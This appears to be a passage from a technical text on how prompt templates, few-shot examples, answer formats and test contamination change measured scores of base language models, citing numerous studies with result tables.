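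One case study shows how a model could reach logical conclusions without using logic. The study relies on two mechanisms that earlier researchers had found inside language models. When a text mentions two people and then repeats one name, the first mechanism predicts the other name. The second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it there.

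Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," these mechanisms together produce "Sam made dinner", which is valid. But if the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", they produce "Ann had lunch". This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since Sam could have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

The team tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to make 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 of the invalid form. They counted how often a model's output began with the exact sentence that the two mechanisms would produce. Most models wrote it for most prompts of both forms. One exception, Gemma 3 1B, wrote it much less often after the invalid prompts. But the exceptions' outputs were mostly near misses, such as a wrong tense or "Ann had dinner", and the team found no sign that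 these models were avoiding the fallacy.

These outputs are good evidence that a valid conclusion can come from a pattern that ignores validity, but weaker evidence that the models cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones. After "Therefore," a document nearly always states a conclusion, and no informative conclusion follows from the premises in the invalid prompt. A writer who has got that far is probably about to commit the fallacy, so the fallacy is a good prediction. A fairer test would use a logic textbook's answer key, where the next word is likely to be "valid" or "invalid". The outputs also fit the two proposed mechanisms but don't prove that those mechanisms produced them.

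The answer key also suggests a strong reply to the whole argument, because in an answer key the plausible text is the correct text. To predict "$100" for a shirt problem it has never seen, a model has to get from $80 and 20% to $100 somehow, whatever its developers trained it to do. If it does this for hundreds of new problems, the score measures an ability to solve them. Similarly, if the tumour classifiers predicted gender correctly for 95% of new patients, they would clearly be picking up information about gender, even though nobody had trained them to.

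This reply works best for high scores. Even then, the problems have to be new, and the model must not be able to get the answer by guessing or copying from the prompt. The paired prompts in the case study are a good check for copying, because a model that only copies will do well on the valid form and badly on the invalid one. The original objection still applies to low scores, because the tester may have written a prompt that a person would read as an answer key, while the model's predictions still give a lot of weight to other kinds of document.

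Chan and colleagues agree that base-model scores are useful for following a model's development, because they often correlate with scores after post-training. They also accept that some techniques can steer a base model towards following instructions, but they want researchers to show that the technique has worked before drawing conclusions about reasoning. They acknowledge that developers often mix instruction data into pretraining, but reply that the rest of the pretraining data still contains plenty of wrong answers.

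### A template that helps one model and ruins another

The best way to frame a question depends on what the model has trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a large collection of competition problems. They presented each question alone, in the chat template for Qwen's mathematics models with a request to reason step by step, and in the *R1 template*, which DeepSeek had used to train a reasoning model directly from a base model. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a user's question and then answers it, and it ends where the assistant's thinking begins. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output answered the question, correctly or not, or just continued the text.

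When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six models, as one would expect from a model trained mainly on ordinary documents. The R1 template made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often, but some outputs still had traces of other kinds of document. In a solution about Pascal's triangle, for example, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", as a character in a script might, and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows.

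The Qwen2.5 models behaved very differently. They answered 100% of the questions when the prompt contained nothing else. Liu and colleagues then measured the accuracy of two of these models on five mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They used greedy decoding and allowed up to 3,000 tokens per response. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average of five tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of five tests |
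|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

With the R1 template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears unable to do any of this mathematics, and it does worse than a model about a fifth of its size. With the question alone, it averages 38.2% and beats the smaller model. The R1 template therefore understates the larger model's ability by at least 38 points on these tests. The averages don't show what went wrong with the template. The responses may have contained bad mathematics, run out of tokens or given answers in a form that the scorer missed.

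Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined to their answers with no markers between them. The developers included question-and-answer data from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math, but the exact layout is a guess. If the guess is right, a bare question works for these models much like the answer key in the shirt example. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, it is more like the start of a worksheet.

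Other teams saw the same pattern in Qwen models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the Qwen2.5-32B base model without a template because this clearly worked better than the other prompts they tried. The Llama and DeepSeek models needed a template, so these results don't support a general rule against using one.

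Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but the model's MATH500 score rose noticeably. Most of the gain only brought the score up to what the original model had already reached with greedy decoding and no template. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute much of the apparent improvement to the model adapting to the template. Training seems to have reversed a drop in score that the template had caused.

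### When a good frame brings out remembered answers

Some of the performance that the template had hidden may have come from memorization. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

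In one example, they cut the question even shorter, to "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?", the rest of the original question, and correctly answered 7. Llama continued with a different question about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and answered that question. That was a reasonable continuation of the text it had. Nobody could work out the original question from those few words, so it must have been in Qwen's training data.

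The pattern disappeared on newer problems. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the shortened questions exactly and answered 2.0% correctly, while Llama also completed none and answered 1.0% correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that older test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, probably through web pages that gave the problems with their solutions.

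A bare MATH500 question looks just like the start of a page that contains the question and its solution, while a chat template adds text around it. A prompt may therefore score high because it brings out remembered answers. If a tester tries several prompts on questions that leaked into the training data and keeps the best one, the choice may favour recall over problem-solving. It is safer to choose the prompt using new problems of the same kind.

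Recall probably does not explain the whole effect of the templates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of 272 shortened Minerva questions exactly, so there was little sign that it had memorised them. But Liu and colleagues found that its Minerva score still varied widely, from 0.0% with the R1 template to 9.9% with Qwen's chat template and 21.3% with the question alone. An exact match is a strict criterion, however, and the model could have seen the same problems in different words.

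Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. With the chat template, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell gradually as the number of steps grew, as one would expect if they were calculating the answers. Training with correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards did not reliably help. The model evidently has some real mathematical skill, but its MATH500 score is a poor measure of how much.

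### Text that does not stop

The frame also affects where a response ends. A base model stops only where a document would probably end, so it may go on to write more exam questions, as in the spoon example. It may also start repeating itself. Once a passage has appeared a few times, an induction head makes another repetition more likely, so the loop can continue until the program reaches its token limit.

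*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The model was given the MATH500 problems in a chat template, asked to reason step by step and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. It got 3.9% right, and its responses averaged about 29,200 tokens. If the responses that stopped normally were about 1,000 tokens long, nearly nine in ten must have reached the limit. Under the same conditions, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a model twice as large, got 58.7% right, and its responses averaged 1,300 tokens. A difference in mathematical skill is unlikely to account for all of that gap.

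The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.3% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. If the model's answers were no worse than guesses, it gave a usable answer to at most about one question in twenty, so we can learn almost nothing from its score about how much science it knows.

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a stronger model. After 20 training steps, its GPQA-Diamond score had risen to 11.4%. The model is unlikely to have learned much science from mathematics solutions, so most of this early gain probably came from giving usable answers more often. Its MATH500 score peaked at 38.2% at step 480. By then the model had been through the training set six times and could well have learned some mathematics.

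A larger model, Gemma3-27B-Base, improved much faster. In 20 steps, its score rose from 26.3% to 65.3% on MATH500 and from 15.5% to 56.9% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Each step used 256 examples, so the model had trained on about 5,000 solutions by then. That is more than enough to teach some mathematical methods, but it can hardly account for a 41-point gain on a broad knowledge test, so the model must have already had much of that knowledge.

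But a short period of fine-tuning can also cause runaway text. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 76.8% on MATH500, with responses of about 900 tokens. After 20 steps on the same long solutions, its score fell to 44.4% and its responses averaged 24,300 tokens. It apparently learned to write long responses before it learned to use the length well. By the end of training, it scored 90.1%, with responses of about 6,600 tokens. Testing the model after 20 steps would therefore have underestimated it more than testing it without any fine-tuning.

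## What few-shot examples supply and what they do not

A few-shot prompt frames a question by putting solved examples before it. For instance, a tester could put two similar problems, with their answers, before the question about the $80 shirt. In one, a coat costs $90 after a 10% discount, so its original price was $100. In the other, a pair of shoes costs $60 after a 25% discount, so its original price was $80.

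These examples could help a base model in four ways. They show that the task is to work out an original price rather than write more shop questions. They show that the answer should be a dollar amount without any working. They show where an answer ends, since a new question follows it. They also contain some information about how to solve the problem, because a model that couldn't reverse a discount might pick up that 90 divided by 0.9 is 100 and 60 divided by 0.75 is 80.

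When few-shot examples show the task, the form of the answer and how it ends, they can only help the model use what it already knows. They could improve its grasp of percentages only if they also gave information about the method.

Examples do not make a base model stop after its answer, because the next thing in the pattern is another shop question. But the model will probably begin that question with the same word or symbol as the earlier ones, so the tester's program can cut the text there.

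### Finding a task the model already knows

One theory treats examples as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. In the earlier formula for framing, each kind of document $d$ had a weight. If examples $e_1, \ldots, e_k$ come first, the weights become

$$P(d \mid e_1, \ldots, e_k) \propto P(d) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(e_i \mid d)$$

The invented numbers for the bare shirt question illustrate the effect, assuming that worksheets, solutions and forum threads differ only in how often a right answer follows a question. One correctly solved example raises the weight of solutions from 0.25 to 0.72 and the chance of a right answer from 0.31 to 0.77. A second example raises that chance to 0.84, and a third to 0.86. The gains shrink quickly as the chance nears its ceiling of 0.90.

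If examples only identify the task, wrong answers in them should do little harm as long as everything else looks right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on classification and multiple-choice tasks. They gave each model 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The six models ranged from 774 million to 175 billion parameters and included the base version of GPT-3.

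Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice tasks, though its classification score fell by nearly 10%. Using more than eight examples helped little, whether the labels were correct or random.

Other changes reduced scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings. When the model had to predict the label from the text, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The kind of text and the set of possible labels therefore mattered more than whether each text had the right label.

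Min and colleagues acknowledge that some of the smaller models barely beat random guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. This weakens the evidence, because random labels cannot lower a model's accuracy much when it is already near chance. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the question and found that the effect of correct labels varied with the setup, including model size and the wordiness of the prompt template.

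### Learning a new rule from the prompt

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. In the first, which they call *task recognition*, a model uses the example texts and the set of labels but ignores which label belongs to which text, whereas in *task learning* it uses the pairing. They gave models 16 classification datasets in three versions: with correct labels, with random labels, and with correct labels replaced by arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1. The third version also left out any description of the task and changed the symbols' meanings from one test item to the next, so a model could work out the meanings only from the examples.

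The experiments used base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Using larger models and longer prompts left scores with random labels about the same but raised scores with renamed labels. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when the labels were renamed to arbitrary symbols as with the ordinary labels. Large models evidently use the pairing of inputs with labels. Min and colleagues had found little sign of this, partly because most of their experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters.

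*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) went further and reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Small models kept using the labels in their usual sense, while large models could follow the reversed examples.

The models learn fairly little in these experiments. A model that works out that 0 means "positive" has learned a code, but it must already be able to tell a positive review from a negative one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the examples to concepts from pretraining. The 2023 study of reversed labels offers better evidence of real learning. Its largest models could do linear classification, which means deciding which side of a boundary a point lies on, when the labels had no inherent meaning. The examples determined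 the boundary's position, so pretraining could not have supplied it.

Studies of the models' internal workings also find two processes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters as they learned arbitrary labels. Certain attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, matched the new item to examples of the same class and copied their label. When the labels were meaningful words, this mechanism accounted for the examples' influence, while the influence of the words' meaning came from elsewhere in the model.

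*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) tracked a model's predictions layer by layer. The correct label ranked above the wrong labels after only a few layers, but the labels as a group did not rank above unrelated words until much later. This order suggests that a base model could favour the correct label over the wrong ones and still give an unrelated word the highest probability. Scoring that compares only the labels' probabilities would mark the model correct, even if it generated the unrelated word.

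### Random labels on newer base models

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the random-label test on Llama 3.1 base models. They used the 8-billion-parameter version to judge whether proposed answers to GSM8K problems were correct, and the 70-billion-parameter version for three other tasks. Random labels had very different effects:

| Task | Result with random labels |
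|---|---|
| Alpaca: choose the better of two responses | One example came within 1 point of several examples with correct labels |
| TruthfulQA: judge answers to misleading questions | Four examples beat zero-shot by about 13 points |
| GSM8K: judge proposed answers | Four examples beat zero-shot by about 10 points and reached about 61%, the peak; correct labels reached about 68% with 16 examples |
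| Gender: guess a blog author's gender | Clearly worse than zero-shot, which scored about 75% |

The Alpaca result fits the recognition account almost perfectly. But on the Gender task, the model seems to have learned from the random labels, as Pan and colleagues' results would predict for a large model. Badly labelled examples can therefore also cause underelicitation.

Correct labels might score higher than random ones because they teach the model something new. To test this, the team replaced the correct labels in an eight-example prompt with the model's own zero-shot predictions, then used the resulting predictions as labels for the next round. On the Gender task, one round was enough to match the score with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, each round brought the score closer to that level, while GSM8K needed at least two rounds for much improvement. The model received no outside information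 about which answers were right, so these gains are good evidence of ability that zero-shot prompting had not revealed.

The method can work only if the model identifies the task the tester intends. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the more elaborate method that Shrivastava and colleagues used for comparison, includes a deliberately impossible case. The correct poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. Without any correct labels, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than chance. It could surely find the word "sun" in a poem, but nothing it was given indicated that this was the task.

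More realistic tasks can have the same problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added signs of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) to GSM8K items. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points, apparently because the models sorted the items by sycophancy instead of correctness. Correct labels are therefore most useful when the same texts also fit another, more obvious task.

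### One worked example in mathematics

A worked solution can show a method from start to finish, which a classification label has little room to do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, mainly studied training on a single problem. In a side experiment, they put the same problem in the prompt with a self-generated solution, without changing the model's parameters. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail depends on the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to find the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7.

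They compared this example with the four that Qwen's developers provide for testing on MATH500. These are the percentages of correct answers, with averages over six mathematics tests:

| Method | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, AMC 2023 | 7B, Minerva | 7B, average | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 51.0 | 35.3 | 11.0 | 22.4 | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem in the prompt | 75.4 | 48.4 | 30.1 | 37.4 | 59.0 | 25.5 |
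| First official example in the prompt | 54.0 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 34.6 | 14.2 |
| Four official examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 49.8 | 18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the wind problem | 79.2 | 60.3 | 27.9 | 40.2 | 72.8 | 35.0 |

The models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training on the wind problem raised the larger model's MATH500 score by 24.4 points. The gain probably doesn't come from new mathematical knowledge, since even the smaller model could already do nearly all of the problem. Of its 128 attempts without training, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 as the answer. In addition, many MATH500 questions are about subjects such as geometry and number theory, where a formula for wind pressure doesn't help.

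But the gain depends heavily on the starting prompt. The larger model's 51.0% without an example is close to the 50.6% that Liu and colleagues measured with Qwen's chat template. They got 69.0% from the question alone, and the example adds only about 6 points to that. The smaller model scored 61.8% in their tests with the question alone, slightly more than the 59.0% it scored here with the example. The two teams' setups may differ in other ways, but apparently most of the improvement on MATH500 could also come from removing a template that didn't suit the models. The example compares better on Minerva, where the larger model scored 30.1% with it and 21.3% with the question alone.

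The example may also help the models finish their responses. In Wang and colleagues' MATH500 tests without an example, up to about 40% of the smaller model's responses and 20% of the larger model's ended in repetition. Only about 60% of the smaller model's responses contained an answer in the required box. When another language model looked for correct answers anywhere in the text, the accuracy was almost the same, at 35.8%. Many responses therefore probably never reached an answer, rather than giving one outside the box.

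A separate training run supports this explanation. The team rewarded the smaller model whenever the program could extract an answer, even if it was wrong. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. A worked example that ends with a boxed answer could have a similar effect without any training.

More examples can be worse than one. The official examples helped the larger model on MATH500 but lowered its AMC score from 35.3% to 20.9%. The cause can't be determined from the scores, but the model may have copied a style of solution that suited the easier problems. A tester who used only the official examples would have concluded that few-shot prompting did nothing for this model on average.

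### Better answers without the requested steps

Few-shot examples can correct a model's answers without correcting the format of its responses. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, wanted to see whether altering one step of a model's written reasoning changed its final answer, so they needed responses with at least three separate steps. They tested the base model Gemma-2-9B on 50 questions from each of three sources, first without examples and then with three worked examples. BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

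| Test | Base, no examples | Base, three examples | Instruct version | Base outputs with three or more steps, given examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 76% | 86.5% | 0% |
| MMLU | 16% | 70% | 74.8% | 0% |
| BBH | 8% | 36% | 57.9% | 22% |

Accuracy gains range from 26 to 54 points, although Jia and Mu give the lower end as 20. On MMLU, the base model scored below the 25% expected from guessing when it had no examples, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. With examples, it came within 5 points of the instruct version. On fifty questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the instruct scores come from much larger sets of questions. The remaining gap on MMLU could therefore be noise, though the gap on BBH is probably real.

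Almost none of the responses had the required steps, however, so Jia and Mu could not use the base model in their main experiment. For their purpose, a correct answer without separate steps was an interface failure. A test that accepts only properly formatted responses would have given the model close to zero on GSM8K. This problem is worse in tasks with tools, where a tester may have to supply the opening steps of a worked transcript.

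### Order, balance and separators

Laying out the same examples differently can also change a model's score, as can changing the proportion of each label. Suppose the wording of a negative review is twice as likely to appear among negative reviews as among positive ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a model that weighed the evidence correctly would give "negative" a probability of 67%. If 12 of the 16 examples are positive and the model applies that proportion to the new review, the odds become three to two in favour of "positive", and the model gets the answer wrong. Balanced examples avoid this error if the test is balanced too. Min and colleagues found that random labels did even less harm when drawn in the proportions of the real data.

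The order of the examples also matters. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work which found that rearranging the same examples can change accuracy a lot, and that the best order for one model is often not the best for another. Models became much less sensitive to order when they had hundreds of examples.

Su and colleagues changed only the character between examples. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. On MMLU, the gap was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no more robust. Naming the separator in the instructions raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

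These were all instruct models, and the examples were inside the user's turn of a chat template, so the results do not show how much a separator matters to a base model. The range between the best and worst of 30 separators can also reflect one very bad choice. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and only 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3% over all separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Most separators must therefore have given scores much closer to the best than to the worst.

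Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar problem in base models. The prompts in an earlier study ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so in ordinary text a separate space token mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved zero-shot scores a little and scores with randomly labelled examples more.

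### Whether examples can replace instruction tuning

If examples can show a base model the task and the form of the answer, they might have much of the same effect as instruction tuning. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this with Llama 2 and Mistral models. They tuned the models themselves on a selection of 37 existing tasks rewritten as instructions, so that they could compare each tuned model with its own base model. The tuned models answered without examples, while the base models answered both with and without them.

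The main base model scored close to chance without examples, but when given examples, its scores across tasks correlated significantly with those of the tuned version. On a set of BIG-Bench tasks unlike those used for tuning, the tuned models beat chance only on tasks where the base models also did so with examples. Both kinds of model did worse when the team replaced helpful input names such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do but does not give it fundamentally new abilities.

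The correlation is weak evidence for this because some tasks are easier than others, and even two unrelated models would probably both do well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones. The BIG-Bench result is more direct evidence, but it covers only a few tasks. It also comes from older models and a simple form of tuning, so it cannot rule out that the long reinforcement learning common today adds abilities. The study does support the narrower point that a base model's zero-shot score can badly underestimate what its tuned version will do, and that its few-shot score is a much better guide.

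Examples may still recover only part of what training brings out. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on the wind problem raised the smaller model's MATH500 score to 72.8%, compared with 59.0% when the problem was only in the prompt. For the larger model, the difference was only 3.8 points.

On other tasks, instruction tuning makes few-shot scores worse. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, compared 18 base models with their instruct versions on 21 few-shot language tasks, including classification, reading comprehension and the extraction of names from text. The base model had the higher average in nine of the 18 pairs. The team also built models in between by mixing the parameters of the two versions. If $W_B$ stands for the base model's parameters and $W_I$ for those of the instruct model, the mixture is

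$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda (W_I - W_B)$$

*Partial adaptation* mixes the base and instruct models in a proportion set by λ, where 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the instruct model. Nine values were tested, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-eighth. The last column of this table compares the mixture that had the best few-shot score with the instruct model on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this test, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, and the score is the percentage of wins against a version of GPT-4.

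| Model | Base, few-shot | Instruct, few-shot | Best mixture, few-shot | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 4/8 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

For all 18 models, the best few-shot score came from a λ below 1, and for 17 it beat both the base and the instruct versions. The largest gain over the better of the two was 2.5 points, for Llama-3 8B. Picking the best of nine mixtures on the same tests favours lucky results, so the smallest gains mean little. But Llama-2 70B gained 5 points over its instruct version, which is hard to explain by luck. In all five of the newest Llama pairs, the instruct version beat the base model, so the instruct versions' disadvantage may be shrinking.

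İrsoy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause models to forget some knowledge, or make their answers so wordy that a program has trouble extracting short ones. Instruction tuning can also make a model less likely to follow unusual examples. In the experiments with reversed labels, it strengthened models' reliance on the ordinary meaning of words more than their ability to learn from the prompt. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruct models could not follow reversed labels on any of its datasets. Further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability, even though none of those labels were reversed. An instruct model can therefore score below its base model on a few-shot test even if it is not hiding any ability.

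## How much of a score depends on wording and on reading the answer

A tester can change many details without changing the task, including the separator between examples, the wording of the instructions, the form of the answer and the program that reads it. On some tests, these choices shift a base model's score by more than 50 points.

### Mean, best score and spread

*Prompt sensitivity* is how far a score moves when the wording or layout changes and the task does not. If $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are prompts that mean the same and $S(p_i)$ is the score with each, a simple measure is the spread:

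$$\text{spread} = \max_i S(p_i) - \min_i S(p_i)$$

Suppose a model scores 60%, 58%, 57%, 55% and 30% with five prompts. A tester who picks one of the prompts at random should expect the mean score, 52%. If only these prompts are permitted, the best score, 60%, comes closest to the model's latent ability. The spread between the best and worst scores, 30 points, is the worst prompt's underelicitation.

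A model that fails every question with every prompt has a spread of zero, so a small spread does not mean that a model is capable. Adding prompts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same prompts. The standard deviation depends less on a single bad prompt than the spread does. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that standard benchmarks and announcements of new models often leave sensitivity out.

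### Letters or full answers

Some of the largest effects on base models come from the form of the answer. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models without examples. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they compared full-text scoring with letter scoring. On MMLU they compared letter scoring with the hybrid of the two methods. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, full text | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
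|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

Guessing would give about 25% on both tests. With letters, GPT-NeoX and Falcon appear to have almost no science knowledge, but with full texts they clearly beat guessing. Mistral and Mixtral score much higher with letters. The choice also changes the measured gaps between models. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge by 7 points with full texts and by 30 with letters.

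Letter scoring requires a model to connect each option with its letter, which the two weakest models in the table may be unable to do. If a model learned to do this partway through pretraining, developers testing it at several points would see its letter score stay near 25% and then jump, even if its knowledge had grown steadily. The table covers only finished models, so it cannot show that this happens. But the possibility is a good reason to check a sudden rise in letter scores against full-text scores before concluding that the model suddenly learned the subject.

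*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison for 22 newer models, half of them base models, on eight tests. Averaged over all the models, scores were 24 to 36 points higher with letters on five tests of science, general knowledge and common sense, and higher with full texts on the other three. The largest difference, 36 points, was on HellaSwag, which asks how a short description of a scene continues. In one example, a man puts bread in a toaster, and the right continuation is that he takes out the toast.

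PIQA's questions are about everyday physical tasks and have two options each, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Model and test | Letters, no examples | Letters, one example | Letters, ten examples | Full text, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 78.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Base, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
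| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ARC-Easy | 67.4 | 49.9 | 37.9 | 55.0 |

The instruct version of Mistral-Small-24B scores 86.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when it answers by letter and sees no examples. The base model scores 61 points lower under the same conditions, but nearly all of that gap comes from the form of the test, not from common sense gained in post-training. A single example raises the base model's score by 49 points, and full-text scoring raises it by 56 without any examples.

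Examples don't always help. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-1B gets steadily worse as the number of examples grows when the answers are letters, but improves from 55.0% with no examples to 70.0% with ten when they are full texts. The better answer form for this model depends on how many examples the prompt contains.

Lee and colleagues suggest that full texts suit tests like HellaSwag because pretraining teaches a model to continue passages. A question such as "Which of the following is renewable?" makes sense only with its list of options, which the full-text prompt leaves out. The full-text prompt also lacks the cue, such as "Answer:", that ends the letter prompt. Without that cue, a base model may predict that another question comes next, which could explain some of the low full-text scores.

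### When the best prompt is only lucky

With differences this large, a tester has good reason to try several prompts and report the best score. But chance also makes scores differ. Suppose a test has 100 items, the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and 20 prompts are equally good. If errors are independent, the score with each prompt has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

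or 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore score about 59.3%, roughly 9 points more than the model's true accuracy. The worst will score about 40.7%. The spread will be nearly 19 points, although the wording makes no difference at all.

In practice, errors are correlated, because some questions are hard however the tester words them. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess is the 9.3 points multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 cuts it to 4.7 points. A longer test also reduces the excess. With 10,000 items and independent errors, the best score from 20 prompts is about 0.9 points too high.

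A tester can remove the excess by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another. In the example, a prompt that scores highest on the first 50 items will score 50% on average on the other 50. The tester can also swap the two halves and average the results, so every item counts towards the final score.

This remedy can instead understate what the model can do when some prompts really are better. Suppose one of the 20 prompts has a true accuracy of 60% and the others 50%. With 50 items to choose on, the better prompt is chosen only about a third of the time, and the average score on the remaining items is between 53% and 54%. That is a fair estimate for a prompt chosen this way, but well below what the model can do with the best prompt. Using more items to choose the prompt would reduce the gap.

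Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the form of the answer for each question, using questions where either letters or full texts had worked better for a given model. With the classifier choosing, Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.0% on PIQA and 83.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 81.2% and 78.5% using full texts alone. They take such gains as a sign of latent ability, but their method may have severely inflated the scores.

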